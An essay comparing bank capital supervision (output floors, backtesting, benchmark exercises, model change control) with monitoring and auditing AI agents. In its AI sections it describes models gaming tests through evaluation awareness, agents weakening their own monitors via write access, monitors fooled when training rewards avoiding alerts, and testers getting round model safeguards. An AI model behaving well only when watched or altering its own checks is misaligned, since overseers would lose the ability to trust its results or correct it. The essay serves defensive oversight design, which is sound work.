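The EU introduced the floor in 2025 and plans to raise it to 72.5% in 2030, with some temporary relief until the end of 2032. Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, estimated that it would eventually raise banks' risk-weighted assets (RWAs) by 8% on average. The day after the American announcement, Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026) reported calls for Europe to loosen its trading rules too, as Barr had feared.

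One option is to make the temporary relief permanent. Walker (2026) found in *Rewriting the output floor* that this would cut requirements more by 2033 than the other options. Part of the relief concerns companies without an external credit rating. When calculating the floor, a bank may give such a company a standardised weight of 65% instead of 100% if the bank's own model puts its PD at 0.5% or less. For the €10 billion portfolio, that lowers the floor from €580 million to €377 million. A bank that reported a PD of 0.25% would then need only the €396 million that its model produces, because that is above the floor. The relief weakens the floor by more than the change in the weight suggests, because it lets the bank's estimate lower the minimum that is supposed to limit it.

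Wilkes (2026), in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*, reported in October that the French regulator wants permanent changes, while supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands have resisted. On 1 December, a senior French official argued that repairs to banks' models, including a large review by the European Central Bank, had already dealt with the variation in RWA (Alexander (2026), *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*). This is a fair argument if the floor's only purpose is to reduce that variation, but it is weaker if the floor also guards against low estimates, since different banks' models can give similar results that are all too low. A review also covers the models that banks have now, whereas the floor will limit the ones they build later.

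The European Banking Authority aims to advise on future revisions before the end of the year (Wilkes, 2026, *EBA brainstorming ways to make capital rules competitive*). The EU plans a wider banking reform by early 2027 (Euronews, 2026, *EU plans banking reform by early 2027 to unlock billions in investment*).

British banks are due to start using the new rules on 1 January 2027, with the full floor from 2030. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Output floor* sets out the same 72.5% rule as the Basel Committee.

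### A fixed limit behind an adaptive alarm

An overseer can use the same device on an alarm that adapts to an AI agent's behaviour. The limit may move, but never to a value more lenient than one that somebody has fixed independently of the agent. A lenient capital requirement is a low one, so a bank has to use the larger of two figures. A lenient alert limit is a high one, because fewer actions exceed it, so the monitor has to use the lower of two:

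- limit in use = the lower of the adaptive limit and the fixed limit

The monitor in this example sends the most suspicious 1% of an agent's 100,000 daily actions to reviewers. Before the agent goes into service, the company finds the score that 1,000 actions exceed on an ordinary day and sets it as the highest review threshold allowed. The table shows an ordinary day, a day when the agent behaves worse, and a day when a software update makes thousands of harmless actions look suspicious. The monitor still ranks every bad action above every harmless one.

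| | Ordinary day | Agent behaves worse | Harmless actions look suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 500 | 3,000 | 500 |
| Reviews with the top-1% rule alone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reviews with the fixed limit added | 1,000 | 3,500 | 5,500 |
| Extra bad actions caught | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Extra false alarms | 0 | 500 | 4,500 |

On the second day, the fixed limit catches the 2,000 bad actions that the top-1% rule misses. On the third, it produces 4,500 false alarms and catches no more bad actions. Reviewing these alarms at five minutes each would take one person 47 working days. The alert count jumps on both days, so the company can't tell which kind of day it is having until it reviews some of the alerts. If a random sample of the extra alerts is nearly all harmless, the company has grounds to ask for a new fixed limit.

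The fixed limit works only if somebody reads the extra alerts. A bank that hits the output floor has to find more capital or hold fewer assets. Similarly, a company with reviewers for 1,000 alerts a day would have to hire more of them or slow the agent to about 29,000 actions a day. This gives the company a reason to choose a more lenient fixed limit than it should.

Some leniency is reasonable. The Basel Committee set the floor at 72.5% of the standardised figure instead of 100% so that internal models could still affect the result, and an alert limit needs room to adapt too. But slow changes then go unnoticed until they reach the fixed limit. For example, the moving-average alarm on file deletions never goes off if deletions grow by 1% a day. If the agent starts at 100 deletions a day, a fixed limit of 300 would set the alarm off on day 111, after deletions had tripled. A fixed limit on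 deletions per customer would avoid false alarms when the company gains customers, provided that the agent doesn't supply the customer count.

The company should also set a separate limit for each kind of work. If it required only a total of at least 1,000 human reviews a day, alerts about the agent's code could fill the quota while nobody checked the emails it sends. Similarly, a bank with room above the floor in one portfolio can understate the risk of another. Separate limits produce more false alarms because each covers fewer actions, so chance variation affects it more.

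The person who sets the fixed value should not be responsible for how much work the agent completes, and the agent should not be able to change the value or the data behind it. The data could come from people doing the same work, or from an earlier version of the agent that the company has tested thoroughly. Recent scores from the current agent are unsuitable, even if a careful engineer picks the number, because the agent's behaviour would then determine the minimum as well as the adaptive limit. The European relief for unrated companies has this flaw. If the concern is that the developer itself may be too lenient, the value has to come from outside the company, as it would under proposals for common minimum thresholds.

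Even a well-chosen fixed limit protects only the threshold, not the scores. If the agent's bad actions start getting low suspicion scores, for example because training has rewarded it for avoiding alerts, they will pass under the fixed limit as easily as under the adaptive one. The overseer has to compare the scores with what the actions actually did to notice this.

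## Checking reported risk against outcomes and common benchmarks

An overseer can borrow two checks from bank supervisors to catch the false scores that a fixed limit lets through. The first is backtesting, in which supervisors compare a bank's past risk estimates with what then happened. This can show that the estimates were too low, but only after enough bad days. The second is a benchmark exercise, in which supervisors give many banks the same imaginary portfolio and compare their estimates of its risk. This can reveal disagreements before anybody loses money, but it doesn't show which bank is right.

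### Counting bad days

A bank's trading losses should exceed its 99% value at risk on about 2.5 of the 250 trading days in a year. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), supervisors count these exceptions every quarter, looking back over 12 months, and place the bank in one of three zones. The zone determines the multiplier applied to the bank's risk estimate.

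| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier, 1996 rules | Multiplier, current rules | Increase in the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | None |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 | 13% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 | 17% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 | 22% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 | 25% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 | 28% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 | 33% |

The current rules, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, call the yellow zone amber. They apply the multiplier to expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, so the old and new multipliers are not directly comparable, but the percentage increases are the same.

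The Basel Committee needed three zones because a year of data is not enough to reliably distinguish good models from bad ones. The next table uses probabilities from the Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. The second column is based on the assumption that trading results follow a normal distribution.

| Share of days the model really covers | Risk understated by | Chance of green | Chance of yellow | Chance of red |
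|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (a sound model) | 0% | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 12% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 19% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 29% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject about one sound model in nine and still accept 44% of the models that understate risk by 12%. Raising the cutoff to ten exceptions would mean they almost never rejected a sound model, but they would accept 97% of the models that understate risk by 12%.

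In the yellow zone, the bank has to show that its model is sound, or its multiplier goes up. The bank's explanation matters because an exception may come from bad luck or from an error, such as dividing by 250 instead of 225. In the red zone, the increase is automatic except in extraordinary circumstances. For example, a single sudden change in the markets can cause ten exceptions. The probabilities in the table assume that each day is independent, and that assumption fails in a crisis.

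The increases are too small on their own to deter a bank from understating its risk, because the Committee chose them mainly to bring a weak model back to the 99% standard. If supervisors applied the multipliers mechanically, a bank that understated its risk by 12% would have an average multiplier about 11% above the minimum, while an honest bank's would be about 2% above it through bad luck. The first bank would still need roughly 4% less capital than the honest one. The rest of the deterrent has to come from investigations, extra charges and the supervisor's power to withdraw the model. Supervisors do use extra charges. In the EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026), 31 of 43 banks had a multiplier above three, and the highest was 5.63. Backtesting alone can produce a multiplier of at most four.

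### Which losses to count

The result of a backtest also depends on how a loss is defined. Suppose a bank reports a value at risk of €5 million, its positions lose €6 million, and it earns €2 million in fees the same day. Its actual loss is €4 million, so the fees hide an exception. Trading during the day can have the opposite effect, by adding losses that the model was not meant to cover. The current rules therefore require two counts of exceptions, one based on actual results and one based on what the bank would have lost if it had held the previous evening's positions unchanged. The higher count determines the zone. A day with missing data also counts as an exception, so a bank cannot improve its record by leaving data out.

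The current rules also test each trading desk, so a cautious desk can't hide a careless one in the bank's total. A desk loses the use of its model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, where about six would be normal. These limits are lenient, since a desk whose losses exceed its value at risk five times as often as they should would stay within the 99% limit about half the time. But exceeding them has a stricter consequence than a higher multiplier, because the desk has to move to the standardised approach, which does not use its model.

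A second desk-level test can reveal problems without waiting for bad days. Every day, the bank calculates the desk's profit or loss on unchanged positions twice, once with the risk model and once with the pricing systems behind its reported profits. If the model leaves out an important source of risk, its results will differ from those of the pricing systems. The desk passes comfortably if, over 250 days, the two series have a rank correlation above 0.80 and the largest gap between their cumulative distributions is below 0.09. If the correlation is below 0.70 or the gap is above 0.12, the desk has to use the standardised approach. It can return to its model only after it passes this test comfortably and has a satisfactory backtesting record for the past 12 months.

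### The same portfolio in every bank's model

In a benchmark exercise, banks all assess the same portfolios, so differences in their capital requirements can't come from differences in their assets. In the first of three exercises that the Basel Committee published in 2013, 15 banks calculated the risk of hypothetical trading portfolios. The Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) attributes about a quarter of the variation on a diversified portfolio to multipliers set by supervisors, rather than to the banks' models.

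In the second exercise, which covered loans, 32 banks assessed a common set of governments, banks and large companies for the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013). The Committee then calculated how far each bank's capital ratio would move from 10% if it used the median risk weights instead of its own. The change was less than one percentage point for 22 banks, but as much as two points for the outliers. The banks largely agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk but disagreed about how risky they were. Similarly, AI agents' confidence scores are often better for ranking cases than as probabilities.

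The third exercise returned to trading, with 17 banks and more complex portfolios. In the December report, also titled *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), the standard deviation of the capital requirement for the two most diversified portfolios was 24–30% of the average. If the average was €100 million, a bank one standard deviation below it would need €70–76 million for the same positions. When the Committee recalculated value at risk using the same length of data and scaling method for every bank, the variation fell by about a third. Banks also disagreed about how much different positions offset each other. For the broadest portfolio, their estimates of this reduction in risk ranged from 60% to 87%. If the separate risks added up to €100 million, the banks at either end of that range would report €40 million and €13 million.

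The European Banking Authority runs such exercises every year. It measures the spread between banks with the 25th and 75th percentiles of their estimates, Q1 and Q3:

- spread = (Q3 − Q1) ÷ (Q3 + Q1)

Its latest trading results, published in June 2026, cover 43 banks in 13 countries. Besides ordinary value at risk, they include stressed value at risk, which uses data from a past crisis, and the incremental risk charge, which covers defaults and downgrades among the bonds and similar assets that a bank trades.

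| Measure | Average spread | Q3 as a multiple of Q1 |
|---|---|---|
| Value at risk | 14% | 1.3 |
| Stressed value at risk | 27% | 1.7 |
| Incremental risk charge | 43% | 2.5 |

The spread for value at risk was 27% in 2021, when the pandemic had made markets volatile, and has since halved. The spread for stressed value at risk rose from 21% to 27% in the latest year. Much of this spread arises because the rules let each bank pick its own crisis period. On the portfolio that combines all asset classes, the spread was 22% across all banks but 10% among those that had picked 2008–2009.

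Some of the disagreement in earlier years came from the exercise itself. Before banks estimate risk, they report what each instrument is worth, which shows whether they understood the instructions. For currency instruments, the spread in these values fell from 19% to 3% after the EBA clarified how to record one type of contract.

Supervisors then look into the unusual results. Of the 39 banks they assessed, 25 were in line with the benchmark and 12 had a good explanation for the difference. One bank's estimates were too low without justification, and another's were too high.

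The results for loans are less reassuring. The EBA (2026) studied banks' actual loans. The range containing 90% of banks' average probabilities of default (PDs) for companies narrowed from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025, while estimates of losses after default showed no clear trend. In several portfolios, supervisors judged 10–13% of estimates too low without justification, but they rarely judged more than 5% of estimates too high. Honest mistakes alone should be split more evenly between low and high estimates, although supervisors have more reason to look for low ones.

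### What agreement does not prove

When most banks make the same error, a benchmark based on their estimates can make an honest bank look wrong. Suppose the correct figure for a portfolio is €100 million, and four banks report €70 million while a fifth reports €100 million. The median is €70 million, so the honest bank is the outlier and has to justify its estimate. A benchmark set at the banks' own median is therefore an influenceable threshold, because the banks together determine it even though no single bank can move it far.

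Comparing banks' estimates with outcomes can expose an error the banks share. When the European Banking Authority (EBA) compared estimated probabilities of default (PDs) with default rates over the ten years to 2024, the PDs were higher on average for every type of loan. This is better than the result for German banks in 2008–2012, whose PDs were too low for loans where PDs were used to set the capital requirement. But the EBA's period contained no slump like 2008, and an average can hide individual banks with low estimates. Banks with very different default rates also often reported similar PDs.

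The other weakness is that banks can learn the test. EU rules describe the hypothetical portfolios in detail, and many of the instruments stay the same from year to year. The EBA attributes the low spread in results partly to this stability, and the law firm A&O Shearman's summary of the 2024 exercise lists banks' "knowledge of the portfolio" among the reasons for the improvement. Familiarity may simply reduce mistakes, but a bank could also adjust its model to give unremarkable results for the published portfolios without improving it for the assets the bank really holds. New instruments help to distinguish between these explanations. Banks' results differed considerably for some of the instruments added in 2023, which the EBA attributed mainly to their novelty.

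The benchmark for trading models is also losing participants. The EBA is not collecting these results in 2026, because it expects most of the banks to move to the standardised approach under the new trading rules.

### Backtesting a developer's claim

An auditor can backtest an AI system in much the same way. Suppose a developer claims that its agent commits a serious breach, such as deleting a customer's files without permission, once per 1,000 sessions. The auditor draws 3,000 past sessions at random and reads the logs. If the claim is true, the auditor should find about three breaches.

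| True breaches per 1,000 sessions | Expected in the sample | Chance of finding 6 or more | Chance of finding 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as claimed) | 3 | 8% | 1% |
| 2 | 6 | 55% | 26% |
| 3 | 9 | 88% | 68% |
| 5 | 15 | 99.7% | 98% |

Eight or more breaches would be strong evidence against the claim, because a truthful developer would have that many in only about one audit in 100. Six or seven would put the developer in a yellow zone, where it would have to explain each breach. However, the audit would often miss a moderate understatement. If the true rate were twice the claimed one, the auditor would still find fewer than eight breaches about three times out of four. A sample of 12,000 sessions with a threshold of 21 breaches would catch that understatement about three times out of four, with about the same risk of a false alarm.

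The bank rules suggest some precautions. The auditor should define a breach before reading any logs, and should count missing logs as breaches. The developer should not choose which sessions are checked. Breach rates should be reported separately for each kind of work, because a total for all customers can hide a high rate in one kind. Breaches can also cluster. If one faulty instruction caused eight of them in one afternoon, the developer may have one problem to fix rather than a generally unsafe agent.

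An AI auditor can count a breach only if somebody recognises it, a problem bank supervisors mostly avoid because trading losses appear in the accounts. If reviewers notice only half of the breaches, an agent with two per 1,000 sessions will seem to have one. The auditor can measure the share that reviewers catch by planting known breaches among the logs and counting how many they find. A backtest also applies only to the version of the model that produced the logs. A bank can use a year of trading days, but a developer may replace its model several times in a year.

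### Events too rare to count

Finding no breaches at all proves less than it seems to. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean sample 5% of the time is a reasonable upper limit on what the auditor can rule out:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an agent completes 3,000 sessions without a serious breach, we can conclude only that its rate of serious breaches is probably below one in 1,000 sessions. An agent that handles a million sessions a day could still commit up to 1,000 serious breaches daily.

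| Rate to rule out | Clean sessions needed | Reading time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 500,000 hours |

The work in the last row would take one person nearly 300 years full-time. Automated reviewers could read faster, but their mistakes would then limit how reliable the result could be. Backtesting is impossible for a catastrophe that must never happen, because the first exception is the event the overseer wanted to prevent.

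Bank supervisors have the same problem with the most extreme risks. The formula for loans aims to cover losses in 99.9% of years, and by the same arithmetic it would take about 3,000 years without a failure to confirm that. The incremental risk charge also uses a 99.9% level over one year, so the EBA cannot check it against daily results as it does value at risk. Banks' estimates of this charge also differ the most. The lack of outcomes to check them against is a plausible reason. The extreme level itself may not be, because when the Basel Committee had banks recalculate the charge at a less extreme level in 2013, the results were not materially different.

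An overseer can learn more quickly from milder events. The desk-level rules do this by counting exceptions at the 97.5% level as well as at 99%. Similarly, an auditor could count how often an agent tries a forbidden action that another safeguard blocks. If such attempts become ten times as common, serious breaches have probably become more likely too. But an auditor can't work out the rate of catastrophes from blocked attempts, because nobody knows how many attempts there are for each catastrophe. The alternative is to create dangerous situations artificially and see what the system does.

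### The same tests for several developers' models

Running the same artificial tests on several developers' models is the AI version of a bank benchmark exercise. Banks report what their models estimate, whereas an AI tester can watch what each system does. This gives the AI version an advantage, because the tester can find that every system in the group fails.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer and made more mistakes. Which company's models did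 better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. OpenAI cautioned against exact comparisons because each company knew its own models much better than the other's.

Government institutes have less of a stake in the ranking. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which compared the Chinese developer's models with American ones. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. The effort required ranged from about ten minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later. A simple ranking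 would have put the second model far ahead without showing that testers had got around the safeguards of both.

Developers could copy the banks' exercise more closely by testing their monitors on the same set of logs. Suppose five developers' monitors read 1,000 logs, in which the organiser has planted 50 breaches. If four monitors find 20 breaches each and the fifth finds 45, the organiser can see that the four are missing more than half, whereas a comparison with the median alone would make the fifth look oversensitive. Bank supervisors can't check banks' models this way, because nobody knows the true risk of a hypothetical portfolio. The organiser would have to write new breaches for each test, because developers could otherwise train their monitors on the old ones.

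### When a system recognises the test

A bank always knows when it is taking part in a benchmark exercise, and an AI system may work out that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) had models rate how likely it was that transcripts came from tests rather than real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test transcript the higher rating about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for chance.

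Good results on behavioural tests may partly reflect the model's awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported that the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated audits. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, misbehaviour became somewhat more common in some cases. In early 2026, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had seen so many signs of test awareness in preliminary testing that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work.

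Test awareness can also reverse a ranking, so that the model that misbehaves more in real use looks safer in tests. Suppose model A misbehaves in 4% of real sessions but recognises three quarters of the tests and never misbehaves in those. Model B misbehaves in 2% of real sessions and never recognises a test.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour in real use | 4% | 2% |
| Tests it recognises | 75% | 0% |
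| Misbehaviour in tests | 1% | 2% |

On the shared test, A looks twice as safe as B, but A is actually half as safe. Training that rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests could produce a model like A, just as repeated exercises could leave a bank's model fitted to familiar portfolios.

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but a model may still recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. An auditor can check the test results against a random sample of real sessions, in which the agent was doing ordinary work. In 3,000 such sessions, the auditor would expect to find about 120 cases of misbehaviour by model A, whereas A's test results predict 30. A gap that large would show that the test does not represent real use, either because A recognised it or because the scenarios were too easy. The auditor can't make this comparison for dangers too rare to appear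 in the sample, and has to rely on the test for those.

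## Who may approve a change to a model or a limit

A backtest loses much of its value when the model changes. Without further rules, a bank could lower its estimates the week after an inspection. Supervisors prevent this through change control, under which a bank may propose changes to the model that sets its capital requirement but may not adopt important ones alone.

### How the EU sorts changes to a bank's model

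*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* divides changes to credit risk models into three classes. Material changes need the supervisor's permission. The bank must give at least two months' notice before making less important changes, which leaves the supervisor time to object. It can make minor changes straight away but must report them at least once a year.

An annex lists kinds of change that always need permission or notice. The size of the capital saving can also move a change into a higher class. A bank needs permission if the change lowers risk-weighted assets (RWA) by 15% or more for the loans that the model covers, or by 1.5% or more for all its credit risk. It has to give notice if RWA for the model's own loans fall by at least 5%. Suppose the €10 billion portfolio from the earlier examples belongs to a bank with €100 billion of RWA for credit risk, and the bank currently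 reports a probability of default (PD) of 1%:

| New PD | Fall in the model's RWA | Capital saved | What the size of the change requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 4% | €28m | A report afterwards |
| 0.8% | 8% | €59m | Two months' notice |
| 0.5% | 25% | €182m | Permission |

The 1.5% test matters most for models that produce a large share of a bank's RWA. If one model produces half of the total, a change that cuts that model's RWA by 3% is enough to require permission.

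The bank has to calculate the effect on the same loans at the same date. Otherwise it could lower its estimates in a month when it took on riskier borrowers, and its total RWA would hardly move. Comparing the two versions of the model on identical loans shows how far the change alone has lowered the threshold.

Other rules make it harder for a bank to put a change in too low a class. A bank that is unsure which class applies must choose the higher one, and it may not split a material change into smaller ones. Once it has permission, it must switch to the new model on the date the supervisor specified or apply again. This prevents it from collecting permissions and using each one when it helps most.

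The size tests can miss a series of small changes, because they compare each change with the model just before it rather than with the one the supervisor last inspected. Four separate changes that each lower RWA by 4.9% would together lower it by 18%, and the bank might only have to report each one afterwards. Medical software can get worse in the same way, which is called bio-creep. The size tests don't add up the changes, but a supervisor can do so from the yearly reports and step in.

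### Using the model that the supervisor sees

The use test is meant to prevent a bank from getting one model approved and then running its business on a different one, in which case the approval would achieve little. OSFI applies the test for as long as the bank uses the model, not only when the bank first asks for approval.

Banks have been slow to meet the test in full. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) looked at general practices at 55 banks and found 639 departures from the ECB's reading of the rules. Model use accounted for 132 of them, more than any other topic. Two thirds of the banks did not use their estimates in some processes where the ECB encourages it, such as collecting overdue debts.

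A more basic objection is that the test can show that a bank uses the approved model but can't rule out that it has others. In Leitner and Yilmaz's theory, a bank shows its regulator only one of several models. Something similar seems to have happened in the German loan data, where banks charged higher interest rates for risks that their reported default probabilities left out.

Supervisors can't solve this by requiring a bank to use the same numbers everywhere, because some differences are legitimate. A bank might estimate a PD of 1% and add 0.2 percentage points for capital purposes to allow for gaps in its data. If it also had to set interest rates using 1.2%, it would overcharge its customers. The direction of the difference matters more than its existence. A bank that sets prices using a lower PD than it reports may be cautious about capital, but one that uses a higher PD for pricing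 should have to explain why.

### What inspectors found in approved models

The ECB began its review in 2016, after concerns that banks' RWA differed for reasons unrelated to risk. Inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and recorded more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them severe. Severe faults were most common in estimates of loss given default (LGD). For loans to households and small businesses, 95% of the investigations that examined LGD found at least one, compared with 67% for the PD.

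Where a fault made the requirement too low, the ECB could impose a limitation, which restricted the model or corrected its results until the bank repaired it. For example, if inspectors think that a PD of 0.5% should be 1%, they can make the bank double it, and the requirement for the €10 billion portfolio immediately rises from €557 million to €739 million. Of the 253 decisions that followed the review, 74% contained at least one limitation. The ECB estimated that the limitations, together with model changes it approved during the review, would raise RWA by about €275 billion, or 12% of the RWA that the inspected models covered.

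That is a large correction to models that supervisors had already approved, but it doesn't measure how far banks had understated their risk. Limitations can only raise RWA, so the review had no equally quick way to correct an estimate that was too high. The ECB also attributes some findings to differences in how national authorities had interpreted the rules, so some banks had probably done what their own supervisors accepted. The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models.

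*Severity over quantity. Drivers of supervisory capital add-ons in internal ratings-based models*, a 2026 ECB working paper by Beyer and Kund, examines what determines the size of a limitation. Its sample is 267 inspections from 2014 to 2020 that ended in a limitation. Inspectors grade each finding from F1 (low) to F4 (very high). The number of F4 findings explained how much a limitation added to RWA, while the number of milder findings did not. Severe findings were especially common under the rules on data, which suggests that supervisors should check compliance with those rules first.

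Severity and size are linked partly because the ECB considers a finding's effect on the bank's capital requirement when grading it. The lack of a link for milder findings is more instructive. An overseer who ranks systems by their number of faults may rate a system with 20 trivial faults as worse than one with a single disastrous fault.

Banks with heavier loan losses relative to their RWA received smaller limitations, and banks with more spare capital received larger ones, the opposite of what one might expect. Beyer and Kund offer several explanations. Risky banks see more defaults, so they may have better data and better models. Inspectors' discretion may add noise. Or a bank may appear to have spare capital because its model understates its risk, in which case a large limitation is appropriate. Both patterns lost statistical significance under a stricter calculation of the margin of error,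 although the sample may be too small for that calculation to be reliable. The patterns give supervisors a reason to check how they set limitations, but are weak evidence that supervisors have been lenient with risky banks.

According to the paper, the limitations required at least €10 billion of additional core capital, while the ECB's fines up to the end of 2020 came to €44.3 million. Banks keep the extra capital, so the two sums are not directly comparable. But if capital costs five percentage points a year more than debt, €10 billion of it costs an extra €500 million a year, over ten times the total fines. Supervisors relied far more on correcting banks' numbers than on punishing banks for them. A correction limits the damage, but it is a weak deterrent because the bank keeps whatever it saved before the inspectors arrived.

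### Faster changes with a cap on the benefit

Prior approval takes up a great deal of the overseer's time. The ECB carried out 74 on-site investigations of models in 2025, and more than 90% of them began with a bank's request to approve a new model or a material change (ECB, 2026). The banks' applications therefore largely determined which models the ECB inspected, and a bank with a bad model and no plans to change it was less likely to be inspected. Delays in approval also kept improvements out of use, including repairs that the ECB had demanded.

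Since 1 October 2026, a bank has been able to introduce most material changes shortly after submitting a complete application, if its internal control function credibly confirms that the new model follows the rules. If the change lowers risk weights, the ECB holds them at 98% of their current level until it has inspected the model on site. A bank that replaced a PD of 1% with 0.5% would at first save €15 million on the €10 billion portfolio instead of €182 million. In sensitive cases, the ECB can still insist on inspecting the model first.

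The bank can therefore use the new model before it is allowed to benefit fully from it. This arrangement depends on measuring the 98% from the last inspected model, because ten changes that each started from the already reduced level could lower risk weights by 18% without an inspection. The arrangement also depends on the bank's internal controls. In the targeted review, internal validation accounted for 14 of the 45 formal findings on banks' general practices, although the ECB reports that banks' validation functions have since improved substantially.

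The EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026), which needs the Commission's endorsement, would reduce the number of changes that require permission. A bank that removed a risk factor or dropped some years of data would normally only have to give notice, unless its risk-weighted assets fell far enough to trigger the size tests. It would still need permission for fundamental changes, such as replacing a simple formula with a neural network. The draft would also tighten the rule against splitting a change into parts. If a bank changed how it treats one type of collateral and later did the same for another, it would generally have to count both as one.

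Under the draft, a bank would need permission for a change that reorders borrowers or moves them between grades in a fundamental way, but each bank would define how large a shift counts as fundamental. Banks could therefore influence this threshold, which makes the fixed 1.5% and 15% tests behind it more important.

The EBA requires a bank to tell its supervisor before it lowers a pass mark in its own validation tests or removes a test without replacing it. The bank can make its tests clearly stricter at once and report the change later.

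### Updates that a regulator approves in advance

Medical software developers face similar delays, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses by approving planned updates in advance. Its 2019 proposal, which Feng and colleagues tested in simulations, became law in December 2022. A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan along with the product. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended updates, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks.

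If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new application, even if software installs them automatically. The FDA's guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). According to the law firm King & Spalding, the test methods in such a plan include acceptance criteria that the manufacturer defines beforehand.

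For example, a program that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays might have a plan that allows retraining on images from new hospitals, as long as the program still identifies at least 90% of ill patients and clears at least 85% of healthy ones in a set of images it has never trained on. A retrained version that scores 92% and 88% could go into use, but one that scores 89% and 95% could not, because it identifies too few ill patients. A version that also looks for tumours could not go into use either, because the plan doesn't mention them.

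This is better than reviewing each update because the manufacturer commits to a pass mark before it knows which version will need to pass. But the manufacturer also drafts the plan, so the FDA has to notice if the tests are too easy. The plan helps only with changes that somebody foresaw, and it prevents bio-creep only if its criteria are fixed figures like those in the example, rather than a requirement to do about as well as the last version.

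### Who may alter an AI system's checks

In software, change control depends on write access, which is permission to alter a file or setting. An agent that maintains a company's software may have write access to the program that monitors the agent, because that program is part of the software. The agent can damage the monitoring program without planning to escape oversight, as OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure about weakened monitoring illustrates.

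The first requirement is therefore that the overseen system cannot write to its limits, its tests or the list of people who receive alerts. The alert list is easy to forget, but if an agent tidying a contact file removes the only engineer on night duty, nobody acts when the alarm goes off, even though the limit is unchanged and the monitor still works. The ban must also cover the data used to calculate a limit, the log of changes, and the settings that control write access.

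The agent can still propose changes, since it may be the first to notice that a limit no longer fits. OSFI expects a bank's policies to specify who proposes a rating, who confirms it and who may enter a change in the system. For changes to an agent's limits, a company can similarly have the agent write the proposal, a person who isn't responsible for the agent's output decide on it, and a separate program install exactly the version that the person approved. Without the separate program, the agent could alter the file between approval and installation.

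A second requirement is to log every change and judge it against a fixed reference. The company can do what EU banks do and run the old and new versions on the same cases. Suppose it keeps a recording of 10,000 actions, in which people have planted 100 breaches:

| Version of the monitor | Alerts | Planted breaches caught |
|---|---|---|
| Last one that people reviewed in full | 400 | 90 |
| In use now, after several small changes | 360 | 86 |
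| Proposed | 330 | 83 |

The proposal misses seven more breaches than the last fully reviewed version but only three more than the version in use, which might seem acceptable in exchange for 30 fewer alerts. A replay like this takes minutes, so a company has less excuse than a bank supervisor for checking only the latest change. The agent must not be able to read the recording, or a change could catch the planted breaches but no others. People also have to add new cases as the agent's work changes, and they should then run the last fully reviewed version on the new set too.

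Third, a change that reduces scrutiny needs a separate approver before it takes effect. A change that increases scrutiny can start at once, as under the EBA's draft, but somebody should review it soon afterwards, because a limit that is too strict can produce so many false alarms that people miss the important alerts. Many changes do both. For example, a new monitor might catch more deleted files but fewer leaked passwords. The company should treat such a change as a reduction, following the EU's rule for doubtful cases.

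### What this costs, and who reviews the reviewers

These rules slow down improvements as well as mistakes. If an agent proposes 300 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, the company needs ten full-time reviewers. With fewer, proposals will pile up and the agent will determine how the reviewers spend their time through its requests, as banks did at the ECB.

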